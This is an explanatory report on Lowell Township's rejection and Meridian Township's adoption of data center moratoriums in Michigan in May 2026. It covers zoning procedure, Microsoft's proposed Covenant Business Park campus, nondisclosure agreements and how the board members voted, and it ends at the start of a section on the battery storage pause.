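# Michigan townships and data center moratoriums: the May 2026 votes in Lowell and Meridian

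## What did the two townships vote on?

In May 2026 two Michigan townships voted on whether to impose a moratorium on data center development. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving applications for a land use while the local government writes rules for it. On May 18 the board of Lowell Charter Township, outside Grand Rapids, rejected a six-month moratorium by 5 votes to 2. On May 19 the board of Meridian Charter Township, east of Lansing, adopted one unanimously.

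Lowell, in Kent County, is much smaller than Meridian, in Ingham County. Lowell had 5,588 registered voters in November 2025, according to Kent County's returns from a local tax vote, *Lowell Charter Township Spongy Moth Suppression Millage Proposal* (2025). Meridian had about 44,000 residents at the 2020 census. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion campus at Lowell's Covenant Business Park, while Meridian had received no proposals, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers*, published the week of the votes.

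### Data centers, and why developers came to Michigan

*What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a University of Michigan guide for local officials, defines a data center as any room or building that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. This definition is broad enough to include a small firm's server closet. Counts of the data centers already in Michigan range from nine to about 75, probably because people define the term differently. Most of these data centers drew little public attention.

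The argument in 2026 is about hyperscale data centers, the very large campuses that serve the biggest cloud and AI companies. Definitions of these vary too. The University of Michigan guide starts at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which would include some fairly ordinary buildings. An explainer from Michigan Public uses 500,000 square feet and 100 to 1,000 megawatts, the electricity demand of 80,000 to 800,000 homes. Electricity demand is the better measure, since a warehouse can have as much floor area but doesn't use as much electricity. One campus planned for Saline Township, in the southeast of the state, would need 1,400 megawatts. All of Michigan's power plants together had a capacity of just over 32,000 megawatts in 2024. A hyperscale center serves a national or multi-region market, so its customers are mostly outside the township that hosts it.

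Developers need a large site near fiber-optic cable and a transmission line with spare capacity, and near water if they plan to use it for cooling. Michigan has the fresh water of the Great Lakes and a cool climate, which lowers cooling costs. In 2024 lawmakers widened the state's sales and use tax exemptions to attract the largest centers, and the University of Michigan guide links that change to the arrival of developers looking for much bigger sites. But 36 states have such incentives, so the exemptions may have helped Michigan match other states more than they gave it an advantage.

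Climate and water cannot be the whole explanation either. The northwestern Lower Peninsula has plenty of land and a cool climate, yet it had no public proposals when The Mining Journal's *How easily could a big data center set up in rural Michigan?* appeared. The region lacks connections to high-voltage transmission lines. Sarah Mills, a University of Michigan planning researcher and co-author of the guide, says there that the biggest developers are "in search of power". In October 2025, the utilities DTE and Consumers Energy announced 6.4 gigawatts of data center deals, according to Michigan Public's explainer, although they were still negotiating or finalizing most of that total.

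### Who runs a charter township

A charter township is a Michigan local government that usually has its own zoning powers. The Michigan Legislature's *Township board* provision gives all of the township's legislative authority to an elected board of seven: a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees. The supervisor presides, but every member's vote counts equally, according to the Michigan Townships Association's *Brief Description of Statutory Duties* (2024). All seven members voted in Lowell's 5-2 decision.

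The board adopts ordinances, including the zoning ordinance. The planning commission, whose members are appointed, holds public hearings, reviews plans and recommends zoning changes to the board, which has the final vote on them.

County government has little say in this. Townships get their zoning power from the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), under which county zoning rules generally do not bind a township that has enacted its own. The City of Lowell, a separate government from the township, shares an interest in Covenant Business Park. By agreement, the city handles taxes and property assessment there and the township keeps planning and zoning, according to FOX 17's *Public hearing on potential data center in Lowell postponed*. The township therefore decides whether a data center may go there.

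### The path of a project

A zoning ordinance has a map that divides the township into districts and a text that lists what owners may build in each. A developer whose project does not fit has to ask the township to change the map or the text. WOOD Radio's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had asked Lowell to change both.

Changing the map is called rezoning. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the township board votes. Lowell's original calendar shows the sequence: FOX 17's *Lowell Planning Commission to consider rezoning for future data center* (2025) listed a commission hearing for December 8, 2025 and a board meeting for December 15. That timetable slipped by months. By June Microsoft was seeking a conditional rezoning, in which the applicant volunteers binding commitments that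 limit how it may use the land. (Microsoft's commitments concern taxes, electricity costs and water.)

A text amendment changes the wording of the ordinance. Microsoft's would add data centers to the permitted uses in the Light Industrial district. The procedure is much the same as for a rezoning, since the zoning act requires townships to adopt amendments in the same manner as the original ordinance. But the amendment would apply more widely than a rezoning, which affects particular parcels. The act requires rules to be uniform for each class of land or buildings within a district, so the new use would in principle be open to every owner of light industrial land in Lowell, including those who had made no commitments to the township.

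A "permitted" use needs no discretionary approval, provided the site plan meets the written standards. A township reviews a special use case by case and can attach conditions to it. The University of Michigan guide suggests that communities consider special use review for larger industrial buildings, because many wrote their industrial rules when few buildings of this size were being proposed. Some developers must go through both a rezoning and a special use review. Planet Detroit reports that the property company Prologis asked to rezone land on 32 Mile Road for industry and research. A company representative told the local planning commission that even if the land were rezoned, Prologis would have to apply separately for a special use before it could build a data center.

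The next step is approval of the site plan, the detailed layout of the property. Each zoning ordinance names the body or official that approves it, and that approver has much less freedom than the board has over a rezoning. The relevant section of the act, the Michigan Legislature's *Submission and approval of site plan* (2006), requires approval of a plan that contains the required information and complies with the ordinance and other applicable law, so a member who dislikes the project needs to find a standard that the plan fails to meet.

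Van Buren Township, near Detroit's main airport, reached this point in October 2026 with a 1-gigawatt Google campus. House (2026) reports in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* that the planning commission heard nearly an hour of comment for and against the project, then approved the final site plan 5-1. Opposition from residents was strong, but Smotrich-Barr (2026) notes in *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* that local zoning bodies have to approve projects that meet the rules. The township has more discretion earlier, when it decides what the rules are and which land they cover.

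State agencies decide other matters separately and need not wait for the township. In Van Buren, the state environmental department approved the wetland permits in August, and the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, approved Google's 20-year power contract with DTE on October 1, both before the local vote. The department also regulates large water withdrawals and emissions from backup generators. The commission can attach conditions to a special power contract, but it has no authority over where a data center goes or whether anyone builds it.

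### What a moratorium stops

Michigan townships word their moratoriums similarly but not identically. Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026), for example, halts the acceptance and processing of "any applications for data centers" for six months or until new zoning rules take effect, whichever comes first. It also lets the board extend the pause by resolution.

| Step | Who decides | During the moratorium |
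|---|---|---|
| Rezoning for a data center | Township board, on the planning commission's recommendation | Stops |
| Text amendment at a data center developer's request | Township board, on the planning commission's recommendation | Stops |
| Text amendment that the township drafts itself | Township board, on the planning commission's recommendation | Continues |
| Special use, where the ordinance requires one | Planning commission, township board or both, depending on the ordinance | Stops |
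| Site plan | The body or official that the ordinance names | Stops |
| State environmental permits | State environmental department | Continues |
| Special power contract with a regulated utility | Michigan Public Service Commission | Continues |

The pause gives the township time to draft regulations, and some ordinances require that work. Almira Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) directs the planning commission to start considering data center regulations as soon as possible. State processes continue during the pause because a township's ordinance governs applications to the township, and the zoning act does not change the state's regulatory authority under other laws.

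The table simplifies what a moratorium covers. Prologis first asked for an ordinary industrial rezoning, with the data center request to come later. A halt on data center applications would clearly cover the second request but might not cover the first. Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lasts a year and covers later stages too: permitting, construction and installation as well as approval. Including those stages matters mainly for a project that already has its zoning approvals, since a developer without them can't build yet.

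A moratorium can also delay a project that someone has already proposed. Garfield Township, near Traverse City, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2026 that put a small data center proposal on hold for at least 12 months, according to *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (Milligan, 2026). Lowell's board, unlike Meridian's, also had to choose whether to pause an existing proposal, in its case for a far larger project.

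### Neither a ban nor an approval

Meridian did not permanently ban data centers, and Lowell did not approve one. A reader could easily conclude otherwise from the Michigan Public headline, which had one township rejecting data centers while another "stays open to them".

Meridian Township's *Zoning Amendment #2026-03 (Data Center Moratorium)* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium on data center applications "while regulations are developed". According to WKAR's *Meridian Township board takes next steps to adopt data center moratorium* (2026), the board had given its first approval on May 7 and could extend the pause. "This is always meant to be temporary," Supervisor Scott Hendrickson says in WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). A permanent ban would have faced a legal obstacle in the zoning act, which with few exceptions forbids townships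 to exclude a land use completely where someone can demonstrate a need for it. On the night it paused data center applications, the board also paused applications for battery energy storage systems (grid-connected installations of large batteries) for six months, through a separate ordinance recorded in Meridian Township's *Zoning Amendment #2026-04 (Battery Energy Storage Systems Moratorium)* (2026).

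Lowell's board rejected a moratorium on data centers. It did not vote on Microsoft's rezoning request, which was still with the planning commission. A township meeting on the proposal in June also ended without a decision, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting*. In material for a March open house, Microsoft (2026) called rezoning the first of many approvals it would need.

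The Lowell board also chose to regulate data centers. At the May 18 meeting it set up a working group of two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens to draft an ordinance, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026). The practical difference between the two townships was that Microsoft's application in Lowell could keep moving during the drafting, which took about as long as the rejected moratorium would have lasted. On November 16 an advisory committee brought the board a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages, with requirements that a developer would have to meet before a project could go forward (Meyer, *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*, 2026).

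## What does Microsoft want to build in Lowell Township?

Microsoft wants to build five data center buildings, an electrical substation, an office building for employees and other supporting structures on undeveloped land beside Interstate 96. It presented the plan to Lowell's planning commission on June 8, 2026, three weeks after the township board voted down the moratorium. Microsoft expects development to take about ten years, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting on Microsoft data center*.

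### The site

The land is Covenant Business Park, a 237-acre site at 4687 Alden Nash Avenue SE, on the corner of Cascade Road, owned by the developer Franklin Partners. About 190 acres are developable, according to *State awards $17.5 million grant to prepare Lowell Township's Covenant Business Park* (2024), an announcement by The Right Place, the Grand Rapids area's economic development organization. The site stood empty for years because it lacked sewer and water infrastructure, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reveals itself as firm behind controversial Michigan data centre*. The Right Place put the cost of preparing it for construction at $35 million, half of which the state grant would cover.

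Residents United for a Healthy Lowell, a local group that opposes the project, complains in its petition *Big Tech Wants Our Community* that residents first heard the land would become a hotel and shops. But by January 2024, The Right Place was already describing the park as a site for industrial and commercial use, without mentioning data centers.

After a March open house, Microsoft wrote in its *Lowell Charter Township public meeting recap* (2026) that it was still "considering the purchase of land". It still owned nothing in the park in June, WOOD Radio reported, although it had already bought land in nearby Gaines and Dorr townships. If Lowell refuses the rezoning, Franklin Partners will presumably still have the land and Microsoft can look elsewhere.

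The layout could also change. Microsoft labeled its March drawings a concept and "not final", and it had told the township in January that design details would come during site plan review. In June, Microsoft was still asking the commission to change the zoning, a step that comes before site plan review, although the industry database Baxtel describes the five-building layout as a "filed site plan".

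### The cost estimate

The estimate of $500 million to $1 billion dates from early December 2025, a month before Microsoft came forward. WGVU's *Public input sought as Lowell leaders considers rezoning for data center* (2025) reported it on December 5, along with estimates of up to 2,000 short-term construction jobs and 250 to 400 permanent ones. A few days later, FOX 17 attributed the range to the City of Lowell. Particle.news' summary *Microsoft Confirms Michigan Data Center Plan, Seeks Pause on Rezoning* attributes it to the township instead, with the spending spread over three to five years.

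Microsoft gave no cost in its January letter or on the display boards for its March open house. News outlets reported only the upper end of the range. *Microsoft Revealed As Controversial Data Center Developer In Michigan Township* (Sen, 2026) described a $1 billion project, as did Michigan Public in May.

The $1 billion figure is a weak guide to the plan Microsoft showed in June, which would take about ten years instead of three to five. It is also low for a hyperscale campus. The Saline Township campus for Oracle and OpenAI is expected to cost $16 billion and use 1,400 megawatts, or about $11 million per megawatt. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for fewer than 90 megawatts, which is below the usual threshold for a hyperscale center. The Lowell campus may be fairly small, or the local estimate may leave out the servers or cover only a first phase.

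### An application without a name on it

The first talks took place under nondisclosure agreements, contracts in which local officials promised not to reveal what the company told them. Residents United says Lowell's agreement dates from January 2025 and lasts five years. The public got confirmation much later, after The Detroit News sent public records requests to 16 communities that tech companies had approached. Lowell Township, the City of Lowell, Gaines Township and Dorr Township all acknowledged signing, according to Michigan News Source. Microsoft said such agreements can protect security and proprietary information during early discussions. Township leaders responded to criticism by pointing out that any final decision would still be made at a public meeting.

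That reply is true, but a public meeting would have been about an unnamed company. Franklin Partners filed the rezoning request as the landowner and would say only that the prospective tenant was American-owned. The timetable was also short, with the developer and local officials holding open houses on December 2 and 3, 2025, less than a week before the planning commission's hearing.

The December 8 hearing did not go ahead because the crowd at the township hall exceeded the building's limit of 121 people. The fire marshal raised safety concerns, and the commission's chair, David Simmonds, moved to adjourn. Simmonds told FOX 17 that the commission had expected a high turnout and considered a larger venue. The commission then scheduled a new hearing for January 12 at Lowell High School.

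That hearing did not take place either. On December 12 the City of Lowell, which supplies the township with water and wastewater services, suspended its part in the project until the tenant gave details of its needs for both, according to FOX 17's *City of Lowell 'suspending its participation' in development of potential data center*. On December 18 the township announced that it was putting the application on hold at Franklin Partners' request. Supervisor Jerry Hale sounded relieved to have the extra time. "We have not been able to get them to commit to anything," Hale says in FOX 17's *'We don't have answers'*, adding that the township had been thinking of pulling back before the city did.

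### On hold, not withdrawn

The township correctly says that it put the original application on hold, although Baxtel's *Microsoft* entry for Lowell lists it as withdrawn in December 2025. WGVU's *Lowell Township data center application paused indefinitely pending more information* (2025) quotes the request by the developer, Franklin Partners, for "an indefinite suspension of the application". Franklin Partners said it would notify the township in writing when it was ready to resume. Two weeks later Microsoft was still calling the rezoning request "pending", and in March FOX 17 described it as paused.

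Franklin Partners had suspended its data center application rather than withdrawn it, and needed only to give written notice to revive it. Lowell's board therefore debated a moratorium in the spring with an application still on file, unlike Meridian's board, which had none.

### Microsoft comes forward

Microsoft (2026) introduced itself in a January 2 letter to Hale, the trustees and the planning commissioners, which the township made public on January 7. Microsoft said it was looking at land in the township, including the business park, and had asked the seller to pause the rezoning so that it could meet residents first. This fits with the December announcements, since the request would have reached the township through Franklin Partners. Microsoft gave very little detail about the project, calling its planning "most preliminary", and had no construction date.

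Hoodline's *Microsoft Gag Order Shredded As West Michigan Towns Finally Talk* (2026), citing The Detroit News, reports that Microsoft released all four West Michigan governments from their nondisclosure agreements in February. This allowed Lowell officials to discuss what they knew. Microsoft then announced that it would stop signing such agreements for its data center proposals, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026). Residents United says that information from the earlier period is still not public.

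The open house followed on March 5 at an event center in the township. Microsoft and the utility Consumers Energy staffed tables where residents could ask questions. Some residents disliked the format, and Sarah Snoeyink, who lives in the area, found it hard to hear the answers over the crowd. Another resident, Jim Turner, started out neutral, but "the more I find out, the more I become against it," he says in FOX 17's *Lowell neighbors speak with Microsoft, Consumers Energy about proposed data center*.

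After the board rejected the moratorium in May, Microsoft told Michigan Public that it would keep listening and "refine our application". By June 8 it had submitted a revised rezoning request.

### The two zoning changes

Microsoft asked for a text amendment and for a conditional rezoning that would move several parcels from an industrial planned unit development to the Light Industrial district. In a planned unit development, the owner and the township agree on a plan for the whole site, often with a mix of uses, and later building must follow that plan instead of a district's standard list of uses.

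Microsoft needs both the rezoning and the amendment. The rezoning would put the business park in a district that does not currently permit data centers, and the amendment would add them to that district's permitted uses.

The amendment would also settle whether a data center counts as light industry. Lowell's ordinance defines light industry partly as an operation "totally contained inside an enclosure" that meets the township's performance standards. A second petition, *No Lowell Data Center*, contends that a center drawing 100 megawatts or more cannot fit that definition. If the board adds data centers to the list by name, future applicants will not have to show that a data center fits the definition.

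After both changes, the township would have little discretion at the site plan stage, so the conditions attached to the rezoning are important.

### Binding commitments and general promises

In December, Hale could not get the developer to commit to anything. Microsoft's revised request includes what the company calls "binding commitments". In a June statement about its Lowell and Gaines applications, the company said these cover property tax, electricity and water. Microsoft promised more at the March open house, but those promises came from its national five-point plan for communities that host its data centers, and the June statement does not make the additional ones binding.

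| Subject | Binding commitment in the revised request | General promise at the March open house |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | Forgo property tax abatements | Not ask municipalities to lower their property tax rates for data centers |
| Electricity | Pay a "fair share" for electricity and infrastructure upgrades | Pay rates high enough to cover the cost of its electricity, and plan new supply with utilities |
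| Water | Use water-efficient designs | Replenish more water than it uses, and pay for any pipes or pumps it needs |
| Jobs | None listed | Train local construction workers and data center staff |
| Community programs | None listed | Offer AI training and invest in local nonprofits |

The tax commitment is the easiest to check, because Microsoft will either seek a property tax abatement or not. The company could still use the sales and use tax exemptions that Michigan offers to large data centers. The other two commitments are harder to check, because Microsoft specified no dollar amount for a fair share and no limit in gallons for a water-efficient design. A township trying to enforce either one would want those numbers in the rezoning agreement.

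Microsoft also said in its June presentation that the design would protect the site's environmental features and keep light pollution low, but neither assurance is on its list of binding commitments. Opponents are particularly concerned about the wetlands on the property. Other items on the March boards, such as ending the use of diesel for backup power by 2030, are company-wide goals.

### Cooling and water

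Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data center has to move outdoors. Microsoft's boards describe several ways to do this, including blowing outside air through the building and, in hot weather, cooling that air by evaporating water into it. For the company's Michigan projects, the boards appear to single out two other methods, air-cooled chillers and chip-level cooling.

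An air-cooled chiller works like a home air conditioner, using refrigeration to remove heat and fans to release it into the air. Microsoft says it uses no water. Chip-level cooling pipes liquid directly to each processor, where it absorbs heat, then releases that heat elsewhere in the system and returns to the chip. Because the loop is closed, the liquid doesn't evaporate and doesn't need constant replacement. The two methods can work together, with the loop collecting heat from the chips and the chillers releasing it.

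Microsoft says that with this design, most of the water at a new data center goes to drinking, handwashing and restrooms, apart from some used in construction and testing. It didn't give a figure in gallons on the boards. The only local estimate dates from December 2025, when Franklin Partners put the center's likely use at 30,000 gallons a day, less than half of what the city's largest customer uses, according to Lowell's city manager, Mike Burns, in FOX 17's *Debate on data center in Lowell puts spotlight on city's water supply*. Hale called that estimate "a little fuzzy".

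The city and township said in December that a development agreement, a contract with the developer, would limit the data center's water use to one-sixth of the capacity of an expanded city water plant. The city hopes to expand the plant to 3 million gallons a day, which would make the limit 500,000 gallons a day, more than 16 times the estimated use of 30,000. The limit doesn't mean that anyone expected the center to use that much, but it would not have assured residents that use would stay near the estimate.

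### The missing power figure

Microsoft has not published how much electricity the Lowell campus would use. Baxtel's entry, online in November 2026, has no megawatt figure from the company or the township. The missing figure matters more because of the choice of cooling, since chillers generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling does.

The available figures do not establish how much power the Lowell campus would need. The "100MW+" figure comes from opponents. Baxtel cites local reporting that the campus would need roughly 50 times the load of Lowell Light & Power, the city's small electric utility, which would not serve it. In July 2025, Consumers Energy announced an agreement to supply up to 1,000 megawatts to a data center customer. Baxtel connects that agreement to Microsoft but notes that it is not tied to one site and may also cover Gaines and Dorr. If the connection is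 right, 1,000 megawatts is the maximum for the sites together, and Lowell's share could be any amount below that.

Consumers' special terms for very large customers don't establish a minimum power demand for Lowell either. They start at 100 megawatts, but a company can reach that total by combining sites of 20 megawatts or more.

Consumers probably has at least a rough figure for the campus's power demand, since Lauren Snyder, a senior vice president at the utility, said at the March open house that it had enough supply to meet that demand. Residents had no figure they could use to check her claim or to work out what a "fair share" of the cost of new power lines and substations would be.

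## Why did Lowell Township's board refuse a moratorium?

News outlets reported reasons from two of the five members who voted no. Andy Vander Ziel wanted the township to consult experts before deciding on any further step, and Carlton Blough wanted a working group to draft a data center ordinance. Neither reason implies support for Microsoft's project. But a moratorium would have given the board time to do both, as residents who had spent four months asking for one pointed out.

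### From January to the first reading

Residents United for a Healthy Lowell began pushing for a moratorium in January 2026, the month Microsoft identified itself as the company behind the project. The group asked for 12 months in its petition, *Big Tech Wants Our Community*. Hundreds of people came to a board meeting at Lowell High School that month even though the project was not on the agenda, according to FOX 17's *Proposed Lowell Microsoft data center sparks heated debate at township board meeting*. Speakers raised water rates, energy bills and health, and repeatedly brought up the lack of transparency. The audience booed one woman who asked her neighbors to give the data center a chance, saying that if nobody else wanted the land, "we aren't going to have any money".

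The board introduced a moratorium ordinance at a first reading on April 20, leaving the vote for a later meeting. Residents packed the high school's performing arts center and one after another asked the board to adopt the ordinance. Supervisor Jerry Hale scheduled the second reading for May 18. Betsy Lopez Wagner, a co-founder of Residents United, saw this as progress and was "really looking forward to what next month brings", she says in FOX 17's *Neighbors push for moratorium on data centers in Lowell Township*.

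### What the moratorium would have halted

The proposed moratorium was for six months, half as long as Residents United had requested. The stated reason for it was the need for more township regulation, according to WGVU News' *Lowell Township weighs six-month moratorium on Microsoft data center development* (2026). FOX 17 described the moratorium residents wanted as covering "new or expanded data centers".

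Microsoft's campus would have been new, but it is less clear that the moratorium would have stopped an application already on file. In April, residents urged the board to halt the current proposal and any similar ones. Whether the moratorium would have done so depends partly on the ordinance's wording on pending applications, which news reports did not quote. A halt on processing applications, like Fruitland Township's, would have frozen Franklin Partners' suspended request even if the developer had given notice to revive it. A halt only on accepting new applications might not have affected that request. Even then, the township could have argued that the updated rezoning request Microsoft submitted by early June counted as a new application.

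Adopted on May 18, a six-month pause would have run until about November 18.

### How the seven members voted

About 120 people came to the performing arts center on May 18. Most of those who spoke supported the moratorium, WGVU reported. Monica Burtt and Ronda Benedict were the only board members who voted for it, according to Hoodline's *Lowell Data Center Showdown* (2026), an article written with AI assistance that summarizes MLive's reporting.

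| Member | Office | Vote on the moratorium | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monica Burtt | Clerk | Yes | Time to write a zoning ordinance that takes account of residents' concerns |
| Ronda Benedict | Treasurer | Yes | None reported |
| Jerry Hale | Supervisor | No | None reported |
| Mark Anderson | Trustee | No | None reported |
| Carlton Blough | Trustee | No | Proposed a working group to draft an ordinance |
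| William Thompson | Trustee | No | None reported |
| Andy Vander Ziel | Trustee | No | Wanted expert advice and a committee first |

Other sources support most of this list. WGVU confirms Burtt's vote and Michigan Public confirms Vander Ziel's. Jessica S's petition, *Recall the Lowell Township Trustees Who Voted Against the Data Center Moratorium*, lists Blough among the no votes. The votes of Hale, Anderson and Thompson can be inferred by elimination. Those three were the officials recall organizers later targeted, according to FOX 17's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances*.

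Burtt said the pause would give the board and the planning commission "time to establish a zoning ordinance" and to consider six months of public comments. News reports did not include Benedict's reasons. *No Lowell Data Center*, a petition from December, lists her as the board's representative on the planning commission, so she would have had a say in the commission's recommendation on the application and then a vote on the board's decision.

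Vander Ziel explained his vote against a moratorium that night mostly by his lack of expertise. "I am not a subject matter expert," he told the meeting, according to Michigan Public, and he wanted the board to "phone a friend" by bringing in people who were. He said the township should be deliberate about any future step, including whether to pass a moratorium, which left open the possibility of a later one.

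Blough suggested that a group of board members, planning commissioners and residents draft a data center ordinance. In a petition to remove him, Jessica S writes that he also admitted to not fully understanding the issues. Vander Ziel said something similar about himself.

The board then voted to create the working group, which Vander Ziel also supported. At its minimum size of seven members, officials outnumber private citizens four to three. The group only advises the board. The planning commission would still have to hold a hearing on the draft, and the board would have to adopt it.

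People on both sides of the moratorium debate supported a committee. Jessica Mazarka, a resident who wanted the moratorium, had offered to help the board set up a committee of experts to put "guardrails" in place. The two sides disagreed about whether Microsoft's application should wait for the committee to finish.

### The residents' case: rules before approvals

Lopez Wagner told WGVU News that a moratorium gives local boards time to research and design zoning that protects residents and ecosystems. The argument is strong in Lowell because Microsoft wants the board to make data centers a permitted use. If the board does so, any noise or water standards it writes later may come too late for Microsoft's project. Lyon Township enacted a 180-day moratorium in May, too late for at least one project there, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers.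 The clock is ticking* (2026).

Unlike negotiation, an ordinance can also impose limits without the company's agreement. For example, Microsoft's later commitment on water has no limit in gallons, and an ordinance could set one.

Distrust was the other main reason residents wanted a moratorium. Ashton Shaw, the resident who wrote *No Lowell Data Center*, says that Franklin Partners and elected officials told an open house in December that they had been talking to the tenant for a few months, and that the next day Lowell's city manager said the discussions began in October 2024. Shaw also says that in February and March 2025 the planning commission added data centers to the uses allowed in the business park's planned unit development zoning, and that nobody raised the change at the public hearing. Residents United dates the township's nondisclosure agreement to January 2025, a month earlier.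 These accounts help explain why residents did not want to rely on the board's assurance that it would look after their interests while the application moved ahead. All of the dates come from opponents of the project, and the order of events does not prove that the agreement led to the zoning change.

The canceled meetings made this worse. After the overcrowded hearing in December, the township called off a planning commission meeting on February 9 because it could not provide the disability accommodations a Residents United member had requested. "Residents feel the board has not been listening," Jamie Thompson, a spokesperson for the group, told MLive, according to Hoodline.

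A six-month moratorium may not have given Lowell enough time to write good rules. An attorney told Michigan Public that even six months to a year might be a "pretty tight timeline" for creating a real regulatory framework, especially for a township that is also revising its master plan. Lowell's advisory committee presented its draft on November 16, as Meyer reported, two days before a moratorium adopted in May would have expired. The township would probably have needed an extension to hold hearings and adopt the ordinance.

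A pause also does little about distrust, because the same board would have written the rules during it.

Many supporters of the moratorium also wanted the township to reject the data center. Residents United asked for a 12-month moratorium and for the township to deny the rezoning "now and in the future". "This data center has no home here in Lowell," Lopez Wagner said in April, and in May Mazarka urged the board to make Lowell famous for having "fought back against the data center and won". Wanting both rules and a refusal is not inconsistent, but a board member would have had some reason to see the moratorium as a first step toward refusing the project. Using a pause to block one applicant carries more legal risk than using it to write rules.

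### The case for going ahead without one

The five members who voted no did not give a full argument against a moratorium in the reported debate, but they could have made a reasonable one in three parts.

The township could write an ordinance without a moratorium, and the committee produced nearly 30 pages in six months with none in force. But the committee could not make the application wait. On June 8, three weeks after the vote, the planning commission heard Microsoft's presentation with no data center ordinance to measure it against. The board could have addressed much of this problem by promising not to decide on the rezoning until the ordinance was ready, but none of the reports of the May meeting mentions such a promise.

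Microsoft was also already negotiating, and by June it was offering binding commitments. If the board wanted concessions, it may not have wanted to stop the talks that were producing them.

A moratorium probably would not have stopped them, though. Microsoft itself had asked for the winter pause in the rezoning. FOX 17 reported in June that when Dorr Township, also in West Michigan, had a moratorium, the company said it "stands in full support of this measure" and wanted to keep working with the township during the pause. Microsoft already owned land in Dorr but none in Covenant Business Park, so it could have left Lowell more easily. Still, six months is a small part of a project that Microsoft expects to take ten years.

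The third part of the argument is that refusing a moratorium approved nothing. Microsoft still needed the rezoning, the text amendment and site plan approval, as well as water and sewer service from the City of Lowell. The board had the final vote on the rezoning and the text amendment and could refuse both. This is the best answer to the claim that the May vote handed the township to Microsoft. It is a weaker answer to the residents' point about the order of decisions, because the township has the least discretion at site plan review, which is when Microsoft planned to supply the design details.

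The board could still give residents most of what a moratorium offered by delaying the rezoning until the ordinance was in place. After the May 18 vote, residents had to rely on the board to do that.

### The site readiness grant

The same night, the board approved a sub-grant agreement under Michigan's Strategic Site Readiness Program, which helps pay to prepare land for industry. (A sub-grant passes on money that another organization has received.) The vote was 4-3, according to Hoodline's summary of MLive, which does not say how each member voted. Only two members had supported the moratorium, so at least one member opposed both the moratorium and the grant agreement, and the board was not split into fixed blocs for and against the business park.

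The program's grant for Covenant Business Park is $17.5 million, half the estimated cost of preparing the site. WGVU reported that the agreement would fund water and sewer upgrades there. Most speakers that night opposed the agreement.

The park had stood empty for years because it lacked water and sewer infrastructure, and Microsoft was the only company publicly known to want it. As opponents saw it, the board had refused to slow the project and then, at the same meeting, agreed to public money that would remove one of the main obstacles to building it. Some skeptics also doubted the state's judgment about large projects. Hoodline, citing Reuters, mentions Michigan's effort to recover about $23.7 million from the developer of a stalled battery plant.

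As far as the dates show, the state did not design the grant for Microsoft. It awarded the grant by January 2024, and opponents date the data center talks to October of that year at the earliest. The Right Place's *Covenant Business Park of Lowell Charter Township* made a general case for preparing the land, because less than 1.66% of the industrial space around Grand Rapids was vacant and the region was losing investment because it lacked sites ready to build on. It mentioned manufacturers and technology firms as possible tenants. Any of them could use water and sewer lines, so a board member could support the grant and still oppose a data center.

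By May 2026, however, Microsoft was the most likely to benefit from state funding for water and sewer service at the park. The company had said at its March open house that it would pay for any pipes or pumps its data centers needed, but it is unclear how much of that cost would remain after the state's contribution.

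## Why did Meridian Township adopt a moratorium with no project proposed?

In the spring of 2026, Meridian had no zoning rules for data centers, and its board wanted them in place before any developer applied to build one. The moratorium had little downside for the township, since it delayed no known project. It probably prevented little development either, because Meridian has almost no vacant industrial land.

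### From the first discussion to publication

The board discussed a moratorium on April 7. Timothy Schmitt, the township's planning director, told members there was "zero indication" that anyone was looking for space in Meridian for a data center or a battery facility, according to minutes that Meridian Township (2026) published with its April 21 agenda. Members favored a pause of six months to a year while they worked on an ordinance. WKAR reported that before the May vote a few members had questioned whether a moratorium was the best course. One suggestion on April 7 was to have the planning staff write guidelines instead.

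On May 7 all seven members voted to introduce both ordinances, one on data centers and one on battery energy storage systems. The draft minutes in the May 19 packet include no public comment on either ordinance (Meridian Township, 2026). By contrast, about 120 people came to Lowell's May 18 meeting.

The board gave final approval to both ordinances on May 19, eight weeks after the first discussion. They were to take effect immediately after publication, and Meridian Township published the data center notice in City Pulse, a Lansing weekly, on June 3.

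### What the data center ordinance halts

The fullest available text of the ordinance is the version the board introduced on May 7, which Meridian Township (2026) printed in that meeting's packet. The June notice summarizes the adopted ordinance in one sentence and mentions no changes.

Ordinance 2026-03 defines a data center as a facility "used primarily" for storing, managing, processing and transmitting digital data. The definition includes supporting equipment such as generators, cooling systems and substations. A server closet in a dentist's office would not count, because the building is used mainly for dentistry. The definition sets no minimum size, so the moratorium covers small stand-alone data centers as well as hyperscale campuses.

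The ordinance halts the permitting, consideration, approval, location, construction and installation of data centers. That goes further than the published notice, which mentions only applications. The ordinance does not list accepting applications among the halted activities, so a developer could perhaps have filed one, but the township could not have considered it during the pause.

The ordinance is ambiguous about how long the pause lasts. It sets a period of six months, subject both to an extension by the board and to "the Township's implementation of regulations". This most likely means that the pause ends early if the township puts rules in place before then. But because the ordinance doesn't say "whichever comes first", someone could argue that the pause continues until rules exist, though that reading would make the extension clause unnecessary.

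The board could extend the pause by resolution, with one vote at one meeting, whereas the ordinance itself needed two votes. The ordinance doesn't limit how long an extension can last. During an extension, but not in the first six months, a landowner can apply in writing for a waiver if the extra time would cause them "immediate and irreparable harm" or if they believe the extension is unlawful. The owner must prove the harm at a public hearing, and the board may then lift the pause as far as necessary to avoid it.

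### Why the board paused batteries as well

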